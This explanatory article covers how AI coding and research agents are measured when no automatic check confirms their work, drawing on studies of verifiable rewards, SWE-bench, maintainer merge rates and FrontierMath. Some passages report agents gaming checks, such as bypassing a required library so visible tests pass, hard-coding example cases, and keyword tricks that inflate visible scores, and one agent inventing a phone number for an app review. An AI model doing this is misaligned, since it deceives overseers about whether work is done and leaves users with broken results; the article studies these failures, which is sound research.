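# How AI agents perform when nothing tells them whether their work is correct

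## What does it mean for a task to give no automatic feedback?

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop: it chooses an action, such as editing a file or running a command, reads the result, and chooses again until it stops. Researchers measure agents mostly on tasks that a program can score, for example by running tests on a bug fix or comparing a math answer with an answer key. Much paid work, such as writing a market analysis or a legal memo, comes with no such program. Someone has to read the result and judge it, and that judgment may be slow, expensive or mistaken. An agent's score on checkable tasks therefore doesn't show how well it performs on other work, or whether it has good reason to treat that work as done when it stops.

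A checker is any program, model or person that accepts or rejects a piece of work. An automatic check is a program that does so by applying a fixed rule. Examples are a test suite, an answer key and a proof assistant (software that verifies every step of a formal mathematical proof). Hard-to-check work is work whose quality no automatic check tracks closely, so people or models must judge it.

### The loop, and how it ends

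*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) describes an early agent for software work in detail. At each turn, the model writes a short piece of reasoning and one command. The surrounding software runs the command and returns the output, which the model reads before writing the next command. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) puts the same cycle in symbols. An action $a_t$ changes the state of the computer from $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$, and the model then picks its next action based on the context so far, $c_t$, and the feedback it observed, $y_t$. The model does not read the state itself, so if a command breaks something and the damage doesn't show in the output, the agent has to check or guess.

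An agent fixing a bug usually inspects the code, proposes a patch (a set of changes to the code), runs tests, and then revises the patch or submits it (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *To Run or Not to Run*). What the agent learns by running code or tests during this process is called execution feedback.

An agent's loop also needs a way to end. *Building effective agents*, a guide from Claude's developer Anthropic, advises that agents get "ground truth" from their environment at each step, and notes that developers often cap the number of iterations. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, the company's coding agent, Claude Code, ordinarily stops when the model judges that it has completed the task or needs more context. If the user sets an explicit goal, a second model checks it each time the agent tries to stop, and sends the agent back to work until it meets the goal or runs out of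 turns. Yang and colleagues' system submitted whatever edits existed once a run had spent four dollars. An agent may therefore stop because its work passed a check, because the model judged the work complete, or because the budget ran out, and the work alone does not show which.

### Three places where a check can be missing

People who call a task "unverifiable" may mean that the agent gets no verdict while it works, that developers had no automatic reward when they trained the model, or that evaluators have no program to score the result. A task can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others.

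A task gives automatic feedback if the agent can obtain a verdict on its work before it stops. A test suite that the agent is allowed to run meets this condition, but an answer key that only the evaluator can access does not, however exact it is.

In training, the check supplies the reward. Reinforcement learning is a method in which a model produces outputs, receives a number for each, and changes so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, takes that number from an automatic check. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), which documents the training of an open language model: an output earns a fixed reward if a program verifies that it is correct, and zero otherwise. The training data usually pair each question with its true answer, as *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning*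 (2026) describes. Formally, training seeks the model $\pi_\theta$ that makes

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{verify}(y, y^*)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

as large as possible. Here $y$ is the model's answer and $y^*$ the true one. The second term is a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for drifting away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), which gives this objective, lists mathematics, code, formal logic, factual questions and games as domains where the method applies.

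For tasks like market analysis, which have no $y^*$, developers can use a reward model, a model trained on human preferences to score outputs during training. People compare pairs of outputs and pick the better one, and the reward model learns to predict their choices. It can score any output, including a market analysis, but the score only predicts human approval. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), a survey, presents RLVR as a way to avoid both the subjectivity of human comparisons and the cost of collecting them. Verifier's law is the claim that AI improves most readily on tasks whose outputs can be checked easily and reliably.

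The standard example of automatic scoring is SWE-bench, a benchmark that Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built from 2,294 real problems in 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives a copy of the code and the text of an issue, typically a bug report or a feature request, and must produce a patch. After submission, evaluators run tests that the agent never sees. At least one of these tests fails on the original code and passes on the human fix, and a median of 51 more check that the patch has not broken what worked before. The patch must pass them all. A partial fix counts as a failure (*Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues*, 2026), and so does a patch that fixes the bug but breaks something else. OpenAI also said that the agent does not see the tests when it introduced SWE-bench Verified, a filtered set of 500 of these problems. In February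 2026 the company stopped reporting scores on that set because, in its view, they increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training, but the scoring method is still a clear example of a check that is available to the evaluator and not to the agent.

Automatic scoring also underlies the best-known summary of progress, the time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an agent completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on most of a set of 170 tasks, ran agents on the same tasks, and fitted a curve for each agent:

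$$p_{\text{success}} = \sigma\big(k\,(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

where $t$ is the human time for the task, $k$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. When $t$ equals $h$ the formula gives exactly one half, so $h$ is the 50% horizon. For o3, an OpenAI model of 2025, it came to about 110 minutes, which later models have left far behind. The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter. A program scored every one of the 170 tasks, so a time horizon measured this way describes work with an automatic check in scoring, whatever the agent could or could not check on the way.

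A task can have an automatic check in one of these places and lack it in another. A benchmark bug fix has hidden tests for scoring, but the agent may have nothing to run while it works except tests it finds or writes. A competition math problem has an answer key in training, but a new problem from a user has none. A market analysis may lack a check in all three places. When Kwa and colleagues rated tasks for "messiness", which was associated with worse agent performance, they listed the lack of any way to check an answer mid-run separately from scoring that is not purely automatic.

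| Kind of work | Automatic check during the work? | In training? | In scoring? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Yes: the proof assistant | Yes: the same program | Yes: the same program |
| Benchmark bug fix | Partly: existing tests and the agent's own | Yes, where test suites exist | Yes: hidden tests |
| Competition mathematics problem | No, beyond redoing the calculation | Yes: the answer key | Yes on a benchmark, no for a fresh problem |
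| Board game | Only that a move is legal | Yes: win or loss | Yes: win or loss |
| Change to a web page | Partly: the page loads, the button responds | Partly: the same signals | Partly: people judge the design |
| Market analysis | No | No: a reward model or human ratings | No: people judge it |

### One bug report, handled three ways

In a hypothetical case, a user reports that an accounting program omits invoices from the last day of the month when it exports them. The program keeps only invoices stamped earlier than the end date, and it treats "31 January" as midnight at the start of that day. A plausible but wrong patch changes "earlier than" to "no later than", which includes an invoice stamped at exactly midnight but still omits one stamped at three in the afternoon.

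**(a) With a full test suite.** Suppose the suite contains a test with an afternoon invoice. The tempting patch fails it, and the agent reads the failure message and tries again. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) describes a set-up in which a command runs the task's target tests on the current edits, then returns the number that passed and the end of the failure log. The system blocks submission until the agent has run these tests on its latest version. If the same tests also decide the score, the agent is getting oracle feedback, which experimenters use as an upper reference because real work seldom offers it. When the agent stops, it has confirmed that the program behaves as specified in every case the suite tests, but those cases may not include time zones.

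A test suite is "full" here only if it includes a test that reproduces the reported fault. The project's existing tests presumably passed on the day the user complained, since otherwise the developers would have had a warning. Those tests can show that a patch broke nothing that worked before, but they can't show that it fixed the fault.

**(b) With only the tests the agent writes.** The agent now has to write that missing test itself, and the test should fail on the old code and pass on the new. Agents do not reliably manage even the first part, showing that the old code fails. *WitnessGym* (2026) measured how often six coding agents could build a running demonstration of a bug across 900 cases. The best, OpenAI's Codex, succeeded on 68.9% of them and the weakest on 18.2%.

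A test that fails before a patch and passes after it may still mislead. In its test, our agent creates an invoice dated 31 January without a time of day, so the program fills in midnight. The test fails before the tempting patch and passes after it, but the agent has written the same mistaken assumption into both. Something like this seems to be common. Lin and colleagues ran Claude Code and Codex on SWE-bench problems and found that in 81–100% of the failed cases they analysed, the patch had passed the checks the agent chose to run and then failed the official tests. With a much weaker open model the share was only 11%, so the agent's own record usually showed that something was still wrong. These percentages cover only failures, so they do not give the chance that a patch is wrong once the agent's own tests pass, which also depends on how many good patches pass them. They do mean that the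 stronger agents' own checks often failed to distinguish bad patches from good ones.

**(c) With no means of running code.** Lin and colleagues created this condition too, by telling the agent not to run the project's tests or scripts and leaving the software those tests depend on uninstalled. The agent can still read the code, so it may trace the date from the export form to the comparison, notice that invoices carry a time of day, and write the correct patch at the first attempt. But when it stops, its record contains only an edit that was applied and an argument that the edit is right. Any further confidence comes from self-verification, a model's judgment of its own output without outside evidence.

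The agent could write the same correct patch in all three settings, but what it can know about that patch differs. In (a) it decides to stop based on evidence that someone else designed, in (b) on evidence that depends on its own reading of the report, and in (c) on reasoning alone.

### Partial signals and late ones

Almost all digital work gives some feedback, such as whether a command crashes, code compiles or a page loads. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* contrasts screenshots, which are rich but need interpreting, with exit codes, the numbers that command-line programs return to signal success or failure. An exit code is unambiguous, but it shows only whether the command ran without error. The agent that Yang and colleagues built had a linter, a program that spots certain mistakes in code without running it, and the system rejected edits that introduced such mistakes. When a command printed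 nothing, the system returned the message "Your command ran successfully and did not produce any output". These features help an agent catch some mistakes and confirm that its commands ran, but they don't show whether the finished work, such as a set of invoices, is correct.

A workable rule is that a signal is evidence of correctness to the extent that it would have been different if the work were wrong. By this rule, the afternoon-invoice test is evidence in the invoice case but successful compilation is not, because the original code, the tempting patch and the correct patch all compile. Anthropic applies similar reasoning in a sample instruction file for Claude Code, which forbids the agent to report a change to a page as complete "based on a successful edit alone". The agent must open the page, click the new control, confirm the expected change and look for new errors. These checks are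 much better evidence than a saved file, but they don't show whether users wanted the new control.

Hidden tests are evidence under the same rule, with the same limits. About a year after *SWE-bench* was released, *SWE-Bench+* (2024) examined 251 patches that had passed every test and found that some were incorrect fixes the tests were too weak to catch.

Feedback can also be informative but late. Suppose the tempting patch ships and a customer complains a month later that invoices are still missing. The complaint came too late to help the agent when it decided to stop, but other people can still use it. A developer can turn it into a test, an evaluator can count it against the agent, and a company with enough such cases could train on them. Some set-ups also return delayed feedback to the agent. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that wakes every five minutes to look at a proposed code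 change, answer reviewers' comments and fix failed tests.

Market analysis is hard to classify. A client can compare a sales forecast with actual sales a year later, but a sound forecast may turn out wrong through bad luck, and advice the client ignored is never tested. A lack of complaints is also weak evidence that the work was correct, since the customer with the missing invoices may not have noticed yet.

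## Why do checkable tasks dominate measured progress?

Most of the well-known figures for AI progress come from tasks that a program can score. One explanation is that models improve fastest on tasks where a program can reward them during training. Another is that researchers build and adopt benchmarks that are easy to score, so improvement on other work goes unrecorded. If the first explanation is right, agents lag on work that a program can't score, such as a market analysis. If the second is right, they may have improved just as much on that work without anyone measuring it. Both could be true, and much of the evidence cited for one fits the other equally well.

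### Training where a program can give the reward

A Sudoku can take an hour to solve and a minute to check. In a July 2025 essay, *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei calls this difference asymmetry of verification and notes that it varies a lot between tasks. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and checking every claim in an essay can take longer than writing it.

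Wei's verifier's law is that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He adds that AI will solve every task that is both possible to solve and easy to verify. By "verifiable" he means five properties:

- Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Speed: checking one solution takes a few seconds.
- Scale: many solutions can go through the check at once.
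- Low noise: the verdict tracks the real quality of the solution closely.
- Continuous reward: it is easy to rank solutions by how good they are, beyond sorting them into right and wrong.

Wei mentions essays and diets as work that can take longer to check than to propose, but he does not rate them on each property. The table below rates both, along with a function that has unit tests (small programs that check whether the function returns the right output for given inputs).

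| Property | Unit-tested function | Essay | New diet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective truth | Yes, if people accept the tests as the specification | On facts, but much less on argument and style | Mostly, once people agree which health outcomes count |
| Speed | Seconds | Minutes to read, hours to check the facts | Years |
| Scale | Thousands of runs at once | Limited by the number of readers | Limited by the number of volunteers |
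| Low noise | As good as the tests' coverage | Poor: readers disagree | Poor: people differ, and many stray from the diet |
| Continuous reward | Partly: the share of tests passed | Partly: readers can rank essays | Yes: a change in blood pressure, for example |

The essay and the diet are both hard to check, but for different reasons. A diet's result is fairly objective but takes years to arrive, so a training run would get very few rewards. An essay can get a rating the same day, but another reader may rate it differently. Faster checking would not settle that disagreement. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) includes a proof that where people disagree about the right answer, no checker with a fixed verdict for each answer can be accurate every time, because any verdict on a disputed answer contradicts some of the judges.

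People can also make a task easier to check by preparing for it. Wei's examples are writing an answer key for a competition problem and writing test cases for code. This takes effort, but a developer can then reuse the key or tests for any number of attempts. Training benefits because the model can go through many rounds of adjustment, each with a clear signal. Wei's best public example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that repeatedly proposes solutions to a problem and improves the ones that score well. One of its problems, finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of a fixed size, has all five properties.

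Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, proposed a similar test in November 2025, based on how far a model can practise a task (quoted in Willison, 2025). The environment has to be resettable, so that a new attempt can start; efficient, so that the model can make many attempts; and rewardable, so that an automated process can score each one. Wei's list mostly describes the check, and Karpathy adds resetting, which concerns the setting in which the work happens. A developer can restore the accounting program and let an agent try the repair again, but an agent cannot unsend a bad offer to a client.

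For tasks that fail these criteria, Karpathy expects progress to depend on generalisation from other training or on "weaker means like imitation" (quoted from a fuller copy of the post at MarketNews). Transfer experiments test how much generalisation occurs. Karpathy (2026) later qualified the idea in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, which a model drafted from his talk and he read before posting. The summary treats a jump in capability as roughly the product of verifiability, training attention, data coverage and economic value. For example, GPT-4 may have improved at chess because OpenAI put much more chess data into its training. Since a program can score chess perfectly, anyone who saw only the improvement might have wrongly credited it to verifiability.

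### Building benchmarks where scoring is cheap

Wei supports his law by observing that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has so far solved them. But he notes that virtually all popular benchmarks of the past ten years have the first four properties, and that a benchmark without them would struggle to become popular. If nearly every task with a published score is easy to check, the scores are weak evidence that hard-to-check tasks improve more slowly, as his law implies.

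The leading benchmarks depend heavily on programs for scoring, including SWE-bench and the original time-horizon tasks from METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. In FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, the model has to submit a short Python function that returns the answer. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns none. ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, compares the number of actions a model takes with a human baseline.

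A score that is easy to compute can still be ambiguous. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the same model scored 62.7% with one version of the surrounding software and 99.9% with another version that preserves more of the model's earlier reasoning.

*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI designed GDPval, a test of professional work, for expert graders, but that people commonly report its results through GDPval-AA, a version graded by a language model. Grading with a model is cheaper, but the tasks are still hard to check.

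Kapoor and colleagues' main argument is that a task must be specified precisely before it can be benchmarked, and developers can then optimise for that specification. They point out that some leading evaluation platforms, such as Harbor, are also used for reinforcement learning. A score can then rise much faster than the ability it is supposed to measure, even if the test questions are kept secret, because the training tasks may closely resemble them. For instance, a model that always guesses can gain marks on multiple-choice medical questions while becoming less useful to a clinician.

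Benchmarks can also understate what agents can do. An agent may fail because it meets a CAPTCHA or a limit on requests, which a person could deal with quickly. And researchers can't repeat expensive attempts hundreds of times to get an average. Kapoor and colleagues therefore propose "open-world evaluations", in which researchers give an agent one long, realistic task and closely study the record of its work. In their first trial, an agent built a simple iPhone app and got it into Apple's App Store with one avoidable human intervention. The run cost about $1,000, nearly all of it spent checking whether Apple had finished its review.

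Their log analysis also showed that the agent had invented a phone number for the review process. A program that checked only whether the app appeared in the store would have recorded a success without detecting this. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that open-world evaluations cannot rank models reliably from a handful of runs. These evaluations show that agents can do some work that benchmarks leave out, but they don't measure a rate of improvement that could be compared with the benchmark curves.

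### FrontierMath Tier 4, from 5% to 97.6%

When Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, launched in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports 13% for GPT-5 Pro, and its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to "The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!" by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the figure as 98%.

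The first and last scores come from different sets of problems, because in June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems and removed another 7. Faulty problems may have held the early scores down, but they cannot account for the whole rise. Even if the best model of July 2025 had solved all 12 of the problems that were later corrected, as well as the two or three that earned it points, it would have solved at most 15 of the 43 problems in the new set, or about a third. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* also records that in January 2026 the organisation found issues with two problems, one of them caused by its automatic grading program.

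A separate concern is that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems in the old set, along with their solutions. If this access had inflated scores, OpenAI's models should have done better on those 28 problems than on the 20 that Epoch AI withheld. GPT-5.4 Pro instead solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of the withheld ones, though the difference was not statistically significant. This is mildly reassuring about GPT-5.4 Pro, but the comparison does not cover GPT-6 Astra.

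Even a real rise of this size fits both explanations. Developers can use answer keys to build rewards for similar problems, as the training explanation requires. But Epoch AI also had to choose problems whose answers a program could compare with a stored one. Finding a useful new definition or a clearer proof of a known result is valuable mathematical work that would not fit this format, so the Tier 4 curve gives no direct evidence of how quickly AI improved at such work.

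### Easy to check and still hard

Factoring large numbers is a simple objection to verifier's law. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, imagines multiplying two 1,000-digit primes and asking someone to recover them from the product. Checking a proposed answer takes a split second, but finding one is practically impossible, and much of internet security depends on this difference.

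The difficulty is that a wrong answer gives no hint of how to improve. Suppose each attempt at a task has probability $p$ of being right and a perfect checker examines $k$ attempts. The chance that at least one is right is then roughly

$$1 - e^{-pk}.$$

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 300 independent attempts give about a 95% chance that at least one succeeds. A random guess at a 1,000-digit prime factor has less than a one in $10^{990}$ chance of being right, so no feasible number of attempts would help. Reinforcement learning has the same problem when every attempt scores zero, because no attempt scores better than the others and can be reinforced.

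Keles, a blogger whose earlier writing on verification Wei recommends, concludes that the limit is "verifiable progress". In chess or programming, comparing two attempts can show which was better, which provides something to learn from, but in factoring all wrong answers look equally wrong. Keles overstates the case by suggesting that no known method essentially beats brute force. Mathematicians have found much faster methods, although none is practical at this size. The point about learning from failed guesses is still correct. It is a stronger objection to Wei's short statement of the law than to his list of properties, because factoring has the first four properties and lacks only continuous reward.

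Open problems in mathematics are a less artificial case. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) required AI systems to prove or disprove 68 unsolved conjectures in Lean, a proof assistant that is about as reliable as any checker that exists. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two of them (3%). Bloom chose the problems partly for their difficulty, and some may be far beyond any current method, so the low score does not contradict Wei's claim about tasks that are "possible to solve". But nobody knows in advance which open problems are possible to solve, which makes that part of the law difficult to test. Given how quickly scores on Tier 4 rose, this score may also rise soon.

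### Whether checking is easier than producing

A more basic objection is that checking a solution may not, in general, be easier than finding one. Many people take the idea that checking is easier from computer science, where NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions a program can check quickly. Most experts believe that some of these problems are much harder to solve than to check. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth replies that this belief concerns only problems already known to be easy to check. His counterexample is that anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it will stop.

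Several commenters thought Wentworth had changed the meanings of "verify" and "generate". One wrote that in NP, "verify" means checking a proof that comes with the answer, but the programmer in Wentworth's example supplies no proof. A buyer could demand one and reject any program whose proof was too hard to follow. Another commenter pointed out that "generate" usually means finding a solution to a given problem, whereas Wentworth used it to mean finding a problem with a known solution. For example, it is easy to produce a number with exactly two prime factors by multiplying two primes, but hard to confirm that a large number has exactly two prime factors from the number alone. Checking is easy if the producer also supplies the two primes.

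One commenter also raised a more practical objection, arguing that delegating work requires only a meaningful chance of catching bad work, and that people can usually confirm a specific flaw once someone points it out. Someone defending the post replied that a checker has to cope with every input, including ones designed to fool it. On this view, everyday experience is misleading because people tend to outsource the work that is easiest to check, which is the selection explanation applied to the economy instead of to benchmarks.

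The commenters' distinction between finding a flaw and ruling out flaws seems the most useful part of the exchange for judging agents. In the accounting example, one missing invoice proves that a patch is wrong, but no equally short piece of evidence proves that the export is right for every date and time zone. An agent can make its work easier to check by attaching evidence, such as a test or the source of each figure in a market analysis. A client could use the sources to confirm the figures but would still have to judge whether the recommendation follows from them.

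For language models, too, the advantage of checking over solving varies by task. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) compares how accurately models solve problems with how accurately they check proposed answers. Checking had the clearest advantage on Sudoku, 3SAT logic puzzles and two sets of mathematics problems. On other tasks, such as recalling facts, checking an answer took essentially the same knowledge as producing it.

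### Data that would separate the explanations

The most direct test would grade both kinds of work the same way. Researchers could draw tasks from real jobs, regardless of how easy they are to score, and run several generations of models on them with equal budgets. Experts would then grade every result, including those a program could score, without knowing which model produced it. If models still improved faster on checkable tasks, selection could not be the whole explanation. If most of the gap disappeared, the scoring method had probably created much of it.

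Such a study would need a common unit. A rise from 5% to 98% on problems with one right answer is hard to compare with a rise in how often experts prefer a model's report to a professional's. Expert preference might work for both, but once most code is correct, graders may have little basis for preferring one program to another. Existing studies of professional work include some of the human judgments needed but usually lack a matched set of checkable tasks.

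Another test would use tasks that a program can score but that developers have not trained models on. Karpathy advises company founders to look for valuable fields with such tasks. If the training explanation is right, progress on these tasks should be slower than in mathematics and code, and should speed up once a developer starts rewarding models for doing them well. If models improved just as quickly without that training, direct rewards would matter less than Wei and Karpathy suggest.

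The timing of past progress could also help show whether reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) drives the gap between checkable and other work. In a review that Willison (2025) quotes, Karpathy says that RLVR became a major new stage of training in 2025. If RLVR is the cause, the gap should have widened faster from about then, whereas a constant habit of measuring only what is easy to score would not produce such a change. Testing this would require experts to grade outputs from models built before and after that change, and developers to disclose which tasks they trained on and when. The test set would also have to remain private, because a public score gives developers a reason to train on the tasks it covers.

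## How often is code that passes its tests still wrong or unusable?

In software, researchers can easily compare an automatic check with human judgment by running a patch against its tests and then asking a programmer to review it. A patch may pass its tests even though it is wrong or no project would use it, which inflates the score, or fail them even though it resolves the issue, which lowers the score. Studies from 2025 and 2026 found many errors of both kinds, though most looked for only one.

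### METR's comparisons with human review

METR's *Research Update* of August 2025 is an early comparison of test results with human review. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, attempted 18 issues that had taken human developers on two large open-source projects between 20 minutes and four hours each. The agent did not see the tests that the developers had written for their own fixes, and its code passed them 38% of the time, give or take 19 percentage points. METR's researchers also read 15 of the submissions and found that none could be merged (added to the project's official code) without substantial extra work.

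Only four of those 15 passed the tests. One of the four got the core functionality wrong. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had missing or substandard documentation, three broke the project's formatting or typing rules, and two had other problems, such as brittle or verbose code. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make these four mergeable, about a third of the average time the original developers spent per issue. Four patches are too few for a reliable rate, and both projects have unusually strict standards.

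METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports a larger comparison. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change submitted for review.) Four maintainers, the people who decide what enters a project, reviewed 296 AI patches for 95 issues in SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5 from September 2025. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and they were not told whether a patch came from a human or an AI.

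Maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches. METR treated this as a measure of how noisy reviewers' decisions are and divided every model's merge rate by it, so a raw rate of 34% became 50%. The adjusted merge rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the test score, compared with 34.9 points before the adjustment. METR concludes that maintainers would reject about half of the patches that passed the tests, even allowing for noise.

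Maintainers rejected some patches for style and others because they broke other code or failed to fix the issue. METR also tried a more lenient standard, counting a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches met this standard, but the models' scores were still roughly half their test scores, so objections to final details don't fully explain the gap.

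The time horizon also depends on whether tests or maintainers judge the code. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, METR calculated a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes from test results and about 8 minutes from maintainers' decisions. These values are rough because SWE-bench gives only broad ranges for how long tasks take humans.

There is much weaker evidence that agents improve more slowly when judged by humans than by tests. Merge rates rose more slowly than test scores, by 9.6 points a year, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR kept only models that were the best available at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is compatible with no difference.

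METR does not present the gap as a fixed limit on what agents can do. The agents had one attempt and no reviewer comments, whereas human developers usually revise their work after feedback. Better instructions might fix many of the style problems. The maintainers also worked without their projects' usual automatic tools, and they may have recognised some of the old human-written patches.

### Wrong code and code that nobody wants

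A maintainer can reject a patch that works, so merge rates do not show how many passing patches are wrong. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) gives an example from a benchmark built by Cognition, which sells a coding agent. The task was to create one function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the rest directly. The output was correct, but a later change to the function would have affected only the first line, and the project's maintainer had made this a reason for rejection.

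Under criteria like these, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest in June 2026, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that Cognition has since moved its leaderboard to version 2.0, so these scores come from an older version of the test and older models.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) added tests to SWE-bench Verified to catch faulty code that the original tests missed. A language model wrote tests for code that was related to each fix but that the existing tests never ran. A model then wrote deliberately faulty patches that still passed, and more tests to catch them. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 (19.78%) of the 11,041 patches from the 30 leading agents that had passed the original tests. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped from first place to fifth.

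In one case, Django, a framework for building websites, had to pass a database password to another program as text. The original test used only a password that was already text, so 25 patches passed even though they didn't convert other types to text and would fail if the password were stored as a number.

Earlier estimates were lower. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) gives 12.75% for the 251 patches that *SWE-Bench+* examined, and 7.8% for passing patches from three systems on SWE-bench Verified. Yu and colleagues searched harder for faults, so their higher figure does not show that agents got worse. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) review 39 studies and benchmarks in *Patch correctness in automated program repair* and decline to combine such rates, because each depends on which patches the researchers sampled and how they judged correctness.

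Wu and colleagues also note that a recorded pass may not mean the tests worked. One early project on automatic repair used the patched copy of the PHP programming language to help run its own tests.

The 20% figure also has a weakness. A model wrote the new tests while looking at the official fix, so they may check for details that the issue never mentioned. Yu and colleagues tried to prevent this by generating alternative patches, having three models vote on which were correct, and loosening any test that a correct patch failed. Some doubtful cases probably remain. In their summary, the Django issue is about how the password reaches the other program and doesn't mention passwords that aren't text. A careful programmer might have anticipated such passwords, but it is debatable whether a patch that doesn't handle them is wrong.

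### When the visible check covers less than the request

Agents can sometimes see test results while they work, which can change what they build. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) gave agents a working data table for web pages, written with the React toolkit, and had them rebuild it in another toolkit, Angular, as a library of parts that other programmers could reuse. The 222 scoring tests operated a demonstration page in a browser and compared its behaviour with the original's.

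In six runs, the agents had no access to these tests and delivered real but incomplete libraries, which passed between 148 and 189 tests. In twelve other runs, the agents could run the tests and see which ones failed, but not how the tests worked. Agents in eleven of those runs ran them, and all eleven libraries passed 221 or 222.

In seven of those eleven, however, the demonstration page's own code handled at least one of four main functions, such as sorting or resizing, while the library's version was unused or missing. One agent put everything in a single file of 1,758 lines and delivered no library, yet passed 221 tests. Ma and colleagues confirmed the pattern by disabling the library's resizing code in two runs that had both scored 222. All 29 resizing tests still passed in one run, while 12 of them failed in the other.

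The tests accurately measured the page's behaviour but did not check whether the page used the library, which the written request required. For half of the runs with access to the tests, the instructions also described them as a development aid and not the goal. The agent using Claude Opus 4.7 built a working library in all three of its runs under those instructions, whereas the agent using GPT-5.5 bypassed the library in both of the runs where it used the tests. With 18 runs on one task, the experiment shows that an agent can bypass a requirement the tests don't check, but not how common this is.

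*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studied a wider range of requests by asking coding agents to build or improve other agents, such as one that translates scientific PDFs. When the task was to create a new agent or edit an existing one, the coding agent could try its work on two example cases. The researchers then tested the work on six unseen cases, which included parts of the written request that the examples left out. A language model scored each result from 0 to 100 using a rubric, and work that failed to run received a zero.

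The best average score among five models was 19.1 on creation and 31.6 on editing. Eleven creation runs finished development scoring at least 90 on the visible cases but averaged 9.9 on the unseen ones. In one of these runs, the builder had written the two example cases into the code.

Some of this fall comes from the test design, because the unseen cases covered more of the request than the visible ones. The comparison is cleaner in Wang and colleagues' optimisation tasks, where both sets of cases came from the same pool. Builders raised an existing agent's score by an average of 13.1 points on visible cases but only 1.8 on unseen ones. On one task, a builder used keywords to match each job to prepared instructions for the visible categories. The score rose by 59.4 points on visible cases and fell by 15.1 on unseen ones.

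Many of the newly created agents didn't run properly. Of 270 attempts on unseen cases, 157 failed basic validity checks, nearly all because the agent crashed or ran out of time. Failures were hard to predict from reading the code. With the weakest model excluded, a grading model rated the code 44.2 on average for deliveries that scored zero and 45.8 for the rest.

Even a narrow check was better than none. On two creation tasks, providing two example cases instead of none raised the average score by about 30 points, but providing four brought no further gain. Each average comes from three runs, and results varied widely between runs. On one editing task, the same model scored 32.8, 33.3 and 90.5 in three attempts.

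### Tests that reject correct work

Programmers can often fix the same bug in different ways. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which 45 of the 177 patches that reviewers judged correct differed from the developers' own code. Tests written alongside one fix may reject the alternatives.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description for 59.4% of the 138.

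In 35.5% of the 138, the tests were too narrow, meaning they required details of one specific solution. For instance, one issue was a request for a tool to read type hints, which are notes in code about what kind of data it expects. The tests imported a function named `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the issue, so a working patch that used any other name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide, meaning they checked for things the agent hadn't been asked to do. In one case, a developer had fixed three issues in a single change and the tests covered all three, but the agent received the description of only one. The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

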